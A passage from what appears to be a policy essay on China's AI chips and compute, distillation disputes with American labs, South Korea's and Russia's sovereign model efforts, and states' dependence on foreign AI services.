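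The larger risk for makers of CUDA-compatible chips is having to follow Nvidia indefinitely. Each time Nvidia adds features to CUDA, they have to work out how to provide them. IBM created the same problem for the Soviet bloc when it moved parts of its operating system into unpublished microcode. PyTorch reduces this risk, since a developer who uses only PyTorch may never write CUDA code. Huawei has moved closer to CUDA without copying it. It said in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would support the same general style of programming, in which many small tasks follow one set of instructions.

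### The machines that make the chips

Chip factories print circuits with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method, so it can print much finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and China cannot buy them.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has used DUV machines instead. A factory can print lines finer than one DUV exposure allows by dividing the pattern among several masks and printing them one after another. Each exposure takes time and must line up with the others to within a few nanometres. A small error ruins the chip, which lowers the yield.

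SMIC used this method to make Huawei's Ascend 910B in a 7-nanometre process, and later to make 5-nanometre chips. These names refer to generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip. TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips, and Lind and Mastanduno say a much larger share of its chips worked.

SMIC still printed the chips on foreign machines. Chinese factories had bought large numbers of DUV machines while they could, partly because Washington announced its restrictions before its allies did. But the machines need maintenance and spare parts, and in 2025 American officials were pressing Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from servicing equipment in China.

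China is therefore trying to make its own machines. Huawei has set up a research centre for chipmaking equipment with about 30,000 employees, many of them from ASML and the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. The government is spending part of the latest phase of its $50 billion chip fund on lithography and design software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

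Hiring engineers may be the most promising part of this effort. Fujitsu gained more from working with Gene Amdahl than East Germany did from stolen documents and samples. A former ASML engineer may know adjustments that keep a machine accurate but do not appear in its drawings. China has also used theft, and ASML has said that a former employee took information about its technology to China. An EUV machine still needs extremely precise lenses, mirrors and materials from many specialised suppliers. A similar dependence on materials and fine mechanics held back Soviet disk drives.

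| Chinese approach | Closest earlier case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend chips and software | Soviet-designed Ural and Elbrus computers | Many customers, open software and large-scale production |
| Chips that run converted CUDA programs | Unified System | Compatibility with program text, with no need to copy Nvidia's instructions |
| Reproducing lithography machines | Soviet and East German efforts to copy chipmaking | Many engineers who have worked for the original manufacturers |
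| Buying, renting or smuggling Nvidia chips | Soviet purchases and smuggling of Western computers | A far larger trade, and access over the internet |

### How much compute China has

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had installed more than 1,000 supernodes with Huawei's older Ascend 910C chip by September. Each holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 of them would contain at most 384,000.

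The Ascend 950 is faster. ChinaTechNews gives a peak of two exaflops, or two billion billion operations a second, using four-bit numbers. The figure probably describes the 1,024-chip system that Huawei prepared for an exhibition in October, because the chips would be implausibly slow if it described the full 8,192-chip machine. Each chip would then perform about two million billion operations a second. Huawei's largest Atlas clusters will join 15,488 chips and reach 120 exaflops, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

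Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, also says the training version of the next chip, the Ascend 960, is now due nine months earlier than planned. But Peddie and Shilov both found that Huawei cannot make enough chips. It has postponed global sales because Chinese demand exceeds supply. Foreign users may still be able to rent the chips, since TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 November as the service's launch date outside China.

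The best evidence that the chips are useful comes from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is a much stronger test than a demonstration, because a chip that failed or ran slowly would immediately affect DeepSeek's users. DeepSeek also published its software for running the model on the chips, so other companies will not have to repeat all of that work.

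However, running a finished model is easier than training one. A company can divide users' questions among many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Training may require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. DeepSeek's announcement is therefore weaker evidence that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for training the most advanced models.

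Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. They estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict the main ways it could expand.

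This 25-to-one ratio is close to the 22-fold gap in computer output that Keldysh reported in 1967, but Keldysh compared two countries, while Somala and Bye compare two companies. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China has other chipmakers and many Nvidia chips, so the gap between what Chinese and American developers can use is probably smaller.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye put its computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

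A single site shows that electricity is not the main limit on China's compute, though it cannot show how much compute China has in total. China can build data centres quickly and power them, but it has too few good chips to put in them.

Imported chips may still be more important than Huawei's. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is over five times Horinger's AI power capacity, and Nvidia's chips do more computation for the same electricity. If the estimate is even roughly right, large numbers of restricted chips are getting past the American embargo, and China still depends on Nvidia while trying to replace it.

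### Absorbing what they obtain

Lind and Mastanduno argue that American officials have drawn the wrong lesson from the Cold War. In their view, the Soviet Union obtained much of the Western technology it wanted but fell behind because its economy could not absorb it. They repeat a story in which Soviet managers made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve, so that it told workers to use both hands and specified the number of turns.

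Some argue that Chinese companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it. The Chinese government often required foreign investors to share technology, and Chinese manufacturers learned to do without those investors. China now accounts for about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. When Huawei lost access to advanced chips for its 5G mobile networks, it redesigned its base stations to use older ones. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, although American officials had hoped to keep China from making chips more advanced than 14 nanometres.

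SMIC's chips are the best evidence for the argument. SMIC used machines that ASML had sold for less demanding work to make chips several generations more advanced than the US government wanted it to have, whereas Soviet engineers got very little out of the complete Japanese factory in Yerevan.

Solar cells and batteries are weaker evidence because Chinese companies learned to make them while they could buy foreign equipment, hire foreign experts and sell all over the world. Their success shows that China can absorb technology in an open market, but not that it can do so when the most important machines are unavailable.

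Levin, Hsu and Cho are less confident about China in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (2023), a paper from Stanford University's Hoover History Lab. They agree that Soviet failures at home mattered more than the embargo. In the 1980s, they note, getting the hardware for a computer centre was trivial compared with finding and organising the engineers, analysts, managers and teachers who made it useful. They think Chinese companies are generally better than Soviet ones at using American technology, but that organisational problems like those of the Soviet Union hold back original research in China and keep imported technology from spreading widely.

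Events over the next three years count against the most pessimistic version of that view. In January 2025 DeepSeek, whose staff had studied at Chinese universities, released a model that rivalled American ones despite using far fewer and less advanced chips. A shortage of engineers or original ideas does not seem to limit Chinese AI. Chinese chipmakers also compete for customers, who can choose between Huawei, Moore Threads and several others, a choice Soviet computer centres did not have.

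The H200 episode gives Levin and colleagues at Hoover some support. Chinese companies wanted more chips and Washington had approved them, but Beijing left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong. Chinese officials may have had a good reason, since every H200 sold could be a lost order for Huawei. But they overruled the companies that knew what they needed, and AI developers suffered for it. Soviet planners did the same to their computer users on a much larger scale, and those users had no outside suppliers to make up for it.

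China's performance with the chipmaking equipment it has is better evidence for judging between the two papers than the compute gap is, and it suggests that Lind and Mastanduno are closer to the truth. The compute gap is less informative because a country that could not buy EUV machines would make fewer chips whether it absorbed technology well or was badly organised.

Their conclusion about policy does not follow so easily. If the Soviet Union could not use much of what it obtained, it lost little when it was denied a machine, and a country that would use the same machine well loses much more. Levin and colleagues make part of this point when they say that restrictions will not change the rate of innovation in a system that cannot exploit foreign technology. China's ability to absorb technology makes it harder to contain, but it also means that China loses more with each machine the controls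 keep out.

### Slower, or more independent?

Lind and Mastanduno suspect that the controls are speeding up Chinese innovation. Scarcity has made Chinese developers write more efficient software and learn to combine different kinds of chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, opposed the controls for a related reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument does not depend on his motives, because Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead and help pay for its next chip.

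Supporters of the controls want to limit the compute available to Chinese developers while the United States extends its lead. Somala and Bye's figures suggest that this is working. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop distillation. Soviet mainframes trailed IBM's by much longer, seven or eight years, but AI models improve much faster than mainframes did, and a model's weights are far easier to distribute than a computer.

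Both sides could be right, because controls may reduce what China can do in 2026 and still leave it less dependent on American suppliers in 2035. The Soviet comparison offers limited help, because the Soviet Union tried to copy Western chips whether or not there was an embargo and never had a company like Huawei competing for customers.

The H200 case is more useful because it shows how China responded when the United States relaxed the rules. The Chinese government blocked most of the chips, which it should have welcomed if American controls were the only reason for its drive for independence. It had also set up its chip fund in 2014, well before the controls. China therefore has other reasons to pursue self-reliance, and lifting the controls now would probably not reverse the policy. But the controls may have persuaded companies to take part. Without them, Alibaba and Tencent would have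 had little reason to pay to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

Separating these influences would require better evidence. If controls speed up China's independence, Huawei's total output should grow faster than Nvidia's, shrinking the 25-to-one ratio between them. Chinese factories should also get a growing share of their equipment from Chinese suppliers without a fall in yield. If controls mainly slow China down, Huawei's designs may keep improving while the number of good chips stays low.

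Chinese companies' purchases would be another useful sign. A company that can legally buy either chip and still chooses Ascend has decided that Huawei's product is good enough. The purchase is much weaker evidence when Beijing has forbidden the alternative.

The rule on renting chips abroad should provide a test of the export controls after the February deadline. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train more of their models inside China and run them overseas. If they can train competitive models on Chinese chips after losing access to rented ones, the controls will have sped up the shift to Chinese chips. If their new models fall further behind, the rented compute was important. Researchers would have to account for the concurrent campaign against distillation, which could also widen the gap, and for the number of Nvidia chips still reaching China illegally.

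### China's own controls

China has also begun to restrict exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers overseas. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would go through a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

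The Soviet Union never had much reason to stop foreigners from copying its mainframes. China's draft suggests that Chinese officials think some of their country's AI technology is worth protecting, though the draft could also give them leverage, as their controls on critical minerals did in 2025.

The draft is narrower than the American rules in one respect. Foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, because the model would stay on the Chinese company's computers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

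## 2023–2026: copying, adapting and training AI models

China cannot make enough AI chips, but anyone with a fast internet connection can copy a finished AI model whose weights are public. *Solar Open 2*, from the Korean start-up Upstage, has about 250 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 500 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour to download on a one-gigabit connection. The copy is exact and produces the same answers as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. By contrast, the engineers of the Unified System spent years getting a machine to produce the same answers as IBM's machines, and factories then had to build every copy.

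But a team can learn little from the weights about how to make the next model. Training starts with random weights. The developer's software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Upstage trained its model on about 12 trillion tokens. The finished weights are the result of these adjustments, but they don't include a record of the texts, the failed experiments or the faults that engineers fixed. Soviet engineers who photographed American chips had a similar problem. AI developers publish some of the missing information in research papers, but a team still has to train models to learn how to use it.

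### Four ways to get a national model

A government can run open weights unchanged, have its engineers train them further, distil a stronger model, or pay for a model trained from scratch.

| Route | Compute | Data | Skill | What the state can change alone | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use open weights unchanged | Four to eight Nvidia H200 chips to run a model like Solar Open 2 | None for training | Running servers and testing answers | Instructions, filters and reference documents | Chips, the licence and someone else's next release |
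| Train open weights further | From a few chips to a small cluster | Thousands of examples, or a large body of local text | Choosing data and checking for damage | Language, specialist knowledge and style | Chips and someone else's next release |
| Distil a stronger model | Similar, plus the cost of the queries | Up to about a million questions with answers | Writing questions and filtering answers | The skills that the examples cover | Access to the stronger model, and a model to train |
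| Train from scratch | About two million hours on Nvidia B200 chips for Solar Open 2 | About 12 trillion tokens | The whole process | Everything, including the design | Chips and published research |

A state that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer closes or a foreign government imposes an embargo, either of which could cut off a model the state reaches over the internet. But if the downloaded model makes mistakes about Korean tax law, for example, officials can only include the law with each question.

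Further training changes the model's weights. Engineers continue training the model to predict text, using new material such as Russian legal texts, or train it on examples of good answers. They usually mix in some older training material, because training only on new text can damage the model's existing abilities.

In distillation, the examples come from a stronger model, called the teacher. To train a small model to calculate wages, a developer might ask the teacher for the take-home pay of someone who earns 200 roubles, gets a 10 per cent bonus and pays 13 per cent tax. The teacher's answer gives the steps: 220 roubles with the bonus, 28.60 in tax, 191.40 left. The developer then trains the small model to predict that text, token by token. After enough varied examples, the small model can usually handle wages that were not among them. It gains only the skills that the questions drew out,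 so it cannot do everything the teacher can.

Distillation needs few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from an American teacher model, OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

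Training from scratch costs far more, though less than spending on chip factories might suggest. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (Ahn, 2026) reports that South Korea's government values six months' use of about 1,000 chips at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. (Each team seems to get its own 1,000 chips, since the price would otherwise be implausibly high.) At that rate, Upstage's two million chip-hours would cost about 18 billion won, or $14 million. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to the cost.

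### How good the free models are

A national model has to compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its 2026 data, which run to about May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was eight points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

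Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI also compares Chinese models, open or closed, with American ones. On the same index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The index covers only released models, so it misses any stronger ones that American companies use internally.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose.

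### The American accusation and the Chinese defence

American officials attribute much of this closeness to distillation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of sending millions of requests to American models since late 2024 and collecting billions of tokens. The agencies called this practice "the core" of how these companies develop AI, not just a supplement.

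According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the companies allegedly used fake accounts, resellers whose systems remove identifying information, and grey-market relay services called transfer stations. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. American companies usually hide this reasoning, which is valuable for training because it includes the steps as well as the result.

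The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's claim that training one of its models had cost $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

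Distillation is legal and common. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing models, so a company that uses it that way may be breaking a contract. The two governments disagree about whether it is also stealing intellectual property.

China had set out its defence before the advisory appeared. On 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It said that Chinese models had followed American ones at very short intervals and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Reuters reported that, in talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft,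 but made no firm commitments.

The ministry's claim that there is no evidence is wrong, at least for distillation itself. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for Qwen models. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* mentions a Western model, Inkling, whose developer learned partly from Kimi. The developer could do so legally because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of their models.

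Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 for it to have been an important teacher, as Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today*. Their developers could still have distilled earlier American models.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

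The most specific public numbers come from Anthropic. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, cites the company's count of more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by Moonshot and more than 13 million by MiniMax. DeepSeek used Claude so little that Lambert expected a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that a typical set of examples for this stage of training contains about a million questions. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have collected enough to matter, although one programming task can take dozens of exchanges.

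Lambert doubts that this accounts for the models' abilities. Beren (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra, shares that doubt in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. Both argue that distilled examples are most useful early on, when a model is first learning to reason in steps, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. In the wage example, the model would generate many answers, a program would check which ones ended in 191.40, and training would make the successful approaches more likely. The model learns from its own attempts, so another company's output helps little at this stage. The hard part is building thousands of varied problems with checks that the model cannot cheat, and each company has to do that itself.

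Beren also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without starting examples. That version was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. American developers pay human experts to write out solutions, and Beren thinks Chinese companies could do the same if they lost access to American models. They prefer distillation because it is cheaper. Zyphra distils models too, so Beren has an interest in defending the practice, but anyone can check the R1 example in DeepSeek's paper.

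On the other side, Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, studied Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. Such papers are better evidence that distillation is widespread than of how much it helps, because they don't show how good the models would have been without it.

Chinese companies have also stayed close to American ones with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined. Distillation probably made up for some of the difference, as did efficient design and published research.

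Test scores may also understate the gap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation works badly on long tasks. If a distilled model makes a small mistake in step three of a hundred, it may end up in a situation that none of the teacher's examples covered and then make a bigger mistake. Short tests do not detect this well. The paper treats the value of distillation as an open question.

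On this evidence, distillation has saved Chinese developers time and money but is probably not the main reason for their progress. Cutting off access would test this better than the American agencies' count of requests, which does not show how the models would have performed without those requests. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot, which lack the data that big technology companies collect from their own products.

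### South Korea's rule

South Korea decided that foreign weights were not good enough for a national model. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the country launched a competition in June 2025 to build a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, gave them computing time and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained.

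The science ministry required teams to develop their models domestically from the initial design onwards. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that a modified foreign model would not qualify, however well it performed. Teams could use open-source tools, but according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), they had to start with fresh weights and train them on independently obtained data. The finished model also had to be free of foreign licensing restrictions.

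The rule soon led to a dispute when, on 1 January 2026, the head of another start-up accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had found 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the values passing through a model within a manageable range.

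These parameters normally start at one and stay fairly close to it, so even unrelated models can look alike. For example, the lists 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 rise and fall in different places, but they are 99 per cent alike by cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing such lists. Upstage's chief executive called the accusation a statistical illusion. On 2 January he showed the model's training logs and saved intermediate versions to about 70 officials and industry representatives, while some 2,000 people watched online, Digital Today reports. The dispute ended with a public apology.

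Naver Cloud, part of Korea's biggest internet company, had a worse problem. Naver admitted that its model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports an analysis that found Naver's encoder and Qwen's 99.51 per cent similar. Separately trained encoders would normally be much less alike, because most weights can be positive or negative.

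The ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. Asia Business Daily reports that scores alone would have eliminated only another team, NC AI. Naver said it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model. The vice-minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, objected mainly because Naver had left Alibaba's weights unchanged. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said teams should train models themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

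Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to change and run a model independently, which does not require training it from scratch. He is correct if the aim is to stop another country from switching a model off, because Alibaba could not have removed its encoder from Naver's computers. Ryu's rule makes more sense as a way of giving Korean engineers practice. Soviet programmers who adapted IBM's operating systems got little practice in designing one, and Korea was paying to avoid the same result.

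The rule did not cover chips, however. The government supplied the teams with Nvidia processors, so an embargo could still have stopped the next round of training, but Upstage was working with a Korean chip company, FuriosaAI.

### The best score and the lowest mark

The ministry admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place. By August all four remaining teams had new models. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026) gives the marks, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the index scores in the first column.

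| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif came last and was eliminated, although its index score was the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry let experts and users award 60 of the 100 marks, and found Motif's model less practical. Motif's ten-point lead on the index gave it only two or three extra marks, and it lost more than that in the users' scoring. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign that teams had trained their models to memorise the test. Motif objected, but by October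 the same three teams were still in the competition.

The marks make some sense if the government wanted public offices to use the winner, since SK Telecom already had large commercial services running on its model. But if the aim was to come close to the world's best, the ministry worked against it by removing the team that was closest.

By then the original target was becoming unreachable. Two finalists are due to emerge in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science minister now wants their models to get closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, which the government could already download. The government also plans a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027. Its budget is almost 40 times the value of six months' chips for the three remaining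 teams.

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thinks that if the new programme produces a better model, companies and public bodies will use it and the first project will lose its purpose. The same problem arises if the better model is foreign and free.

The government has promised a public service, AI for Everyone, for 15 December, and says it performs 90 per cent as well as paid foreign services. Eastmoney's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026) relays a Korean report of gaps of up to 58 points out of 100 between the participating companies' own models and the leading foreign models in Artificial Analysis's data for 2 December. Fifty-eight points is the widest gap, and users of an everyday service may not need the strongest model, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with the government's claim.

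Roughly a year after starting, Korea had several teams that could train a large model from scratch. Ryu said in August that their models had come closer to the world's best since the first round. No team in the competition produced a model near the frontier, and it is not yet known whether Koreans will choose the winning model over a foreign one.

### Russia's sovereign models

Russia also has a sovereign AI policy, but much less compute to support it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026), a new Russian law puts domestic models under state control, and the government wants to sell the same arrangement to other countries.

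The state can decide which model a ministry uses and what that model may answer, but this control cannot give Russia the ability to train the next one. Much depends on how officials treat models that Russian companies build on foreign weights. The Russia Program reports that AI programs have had to meet separate criteria to enter the state register of Russian software since March 2026, and that companies must disclose licence payments abroad. Those disclosures would not by themselves reveal that a program uses a Chinese base model, because many Chinese weights are free.

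T-Bank, a large private bank, says openly that it built its T-lite and T-Pro models, released in late 2024, on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its engineers continued the training with Russian web pages, books, computer code and the bank's own data. The bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch. It got a family of Russian-language models that it could run itself and publish. For T-Pro 2.0, it moved to Qwen 3, much as the Unified System's designers had followed IBM from the System/360 to the System/370, though T-Bank could start as soon as it had downloaded the new weights.

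It is less clear whether Russia's biggest AI developers build on Chinese models. The Russia Program says that prominent products from Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber are "reportedly" Chinese models with further training. That is much weaker evidence than T-Bank's own account, and it is not enough to count either company's models as Chinese. Training logs like the ones Upstage showed would help settle the question.

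Sber describes Russia as a country with sovereign models to offer. At a forum for the BRICS+ group of emerging economies in November 2026, its first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that Russia had two sovereign models and that some fields should use only those. Smirnov (2026), in *Интернационал в сфере ИИ*, reports that Vedyakhin also warned against isolation and defined real sovereignty as being able to choose and combine solutions. As an example of cooperation, Vedyakhin described a sale by PhosAgro, a Russian fertiliser company, in which software agents built on Sber's GigaChat and India's BharatGPT agreed a price, prepared the documents and signed the contract.

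The sale shows that two countries' systems can work together, but not that either country could build its system alone. A government considering a Russian model should ask whose weights it uses. If they are Alibaba's, the government could download them itself, so it would be paying Russia for adaptation and support. If the model also runs on Russian computers under Russian state control, the government would be adding another foreign supplier.

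### When adapting leads to original work

Chinese developers have done the most to turn other people's models into work of their own. Several used output from American models while also training large base models and inventing methods that others now copy. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says some Chinese companies started building such models only after DeepSeek's success and took about six months to get close to the best open ones. DeepSeek's published weights and papers must have helped, but the companies still had to do their own training. Open weights have also led to many smaller adaptations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Most such derivatives add a skill or a language and rely on Alibaba for the base model.

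Naver is the clearest case of borrowing in place of original work, because it used Alibaba's encoder despite having its own. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 saw the same danger in distillation, warning that relying on it too heavily could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for stronger companies' breakthroughs.

T-Bank is harder to judge. If the saving really was 90 per cent, training a model from scratch would have cost ten times as much, and the bank might not have done it. The Russia Program argues that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch because they lack the chips. If so, Qwen did not replace a Russian base model, because none would have been built. The bank's engineers learned to prepare Russian data and train a large model further, which would be useful if they ever got enough compute to train one from scratch. Until then, they have to wait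 for Alibaba to release each model before they can improve it.

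## 2023–2026: states that rely on foreign chips and AI services

T-Bank has downloaded Qwen's weights, so it can keep running the model for as long as it has working chips. Most governments and companies that use foreign AI have less control, because they send questions to a model on the developer's computers or run their own software in an American cloud company's data centre. The EU gets about 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to official figures in Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026).

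### What stops at once and what wears down

When an office sends a question to a model over the internet, the developer's server checks the office's account, runs the model and returns an answer. If the developer closes the account, the office gets no more answers. It can move to another company's model, but its staff first have to check that the new model does their work properly.

Losing a cloud service can be worse, because the customer's own data and programs are on the supplier's computers. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 per cent, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within days.

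A ban on chip sales works much more slowly. Suppose a national data centre has 10,000 chips, 5 per cent of them fail each year and it cannot buy replacements. After three years it still has about 8,600, but a rival that started with the same capacity and doubled it every year would have about nine times as much. A tax office running an existing model might hardly notice the ban, while a company trying to train a competitive new model would soon fall behind.

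Software updates and maintenance fall between these extremes. After Western software companies suspended support in 2022, Russian customers could generally keep using installed programs but could no longer count on the makers to fix newly discovered security flaws. Some software checks its licence over the internet and stops working when the check fails.

| What the state loses | First effect | What still works |
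|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Questions fail at once | Other suppliers' models and downloaded weights |
| Cloud services | Programs stop and data may be out of reach | Copies that the customer keeps elsewhere |
| Software updates | New flaws stay open | Most installed software |
| Maintenance and spare parts | Breakdowns last longer | Machines that have not yet failed |
| New chips | Expansion stops | Chips already in place |

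### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive. The company had to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

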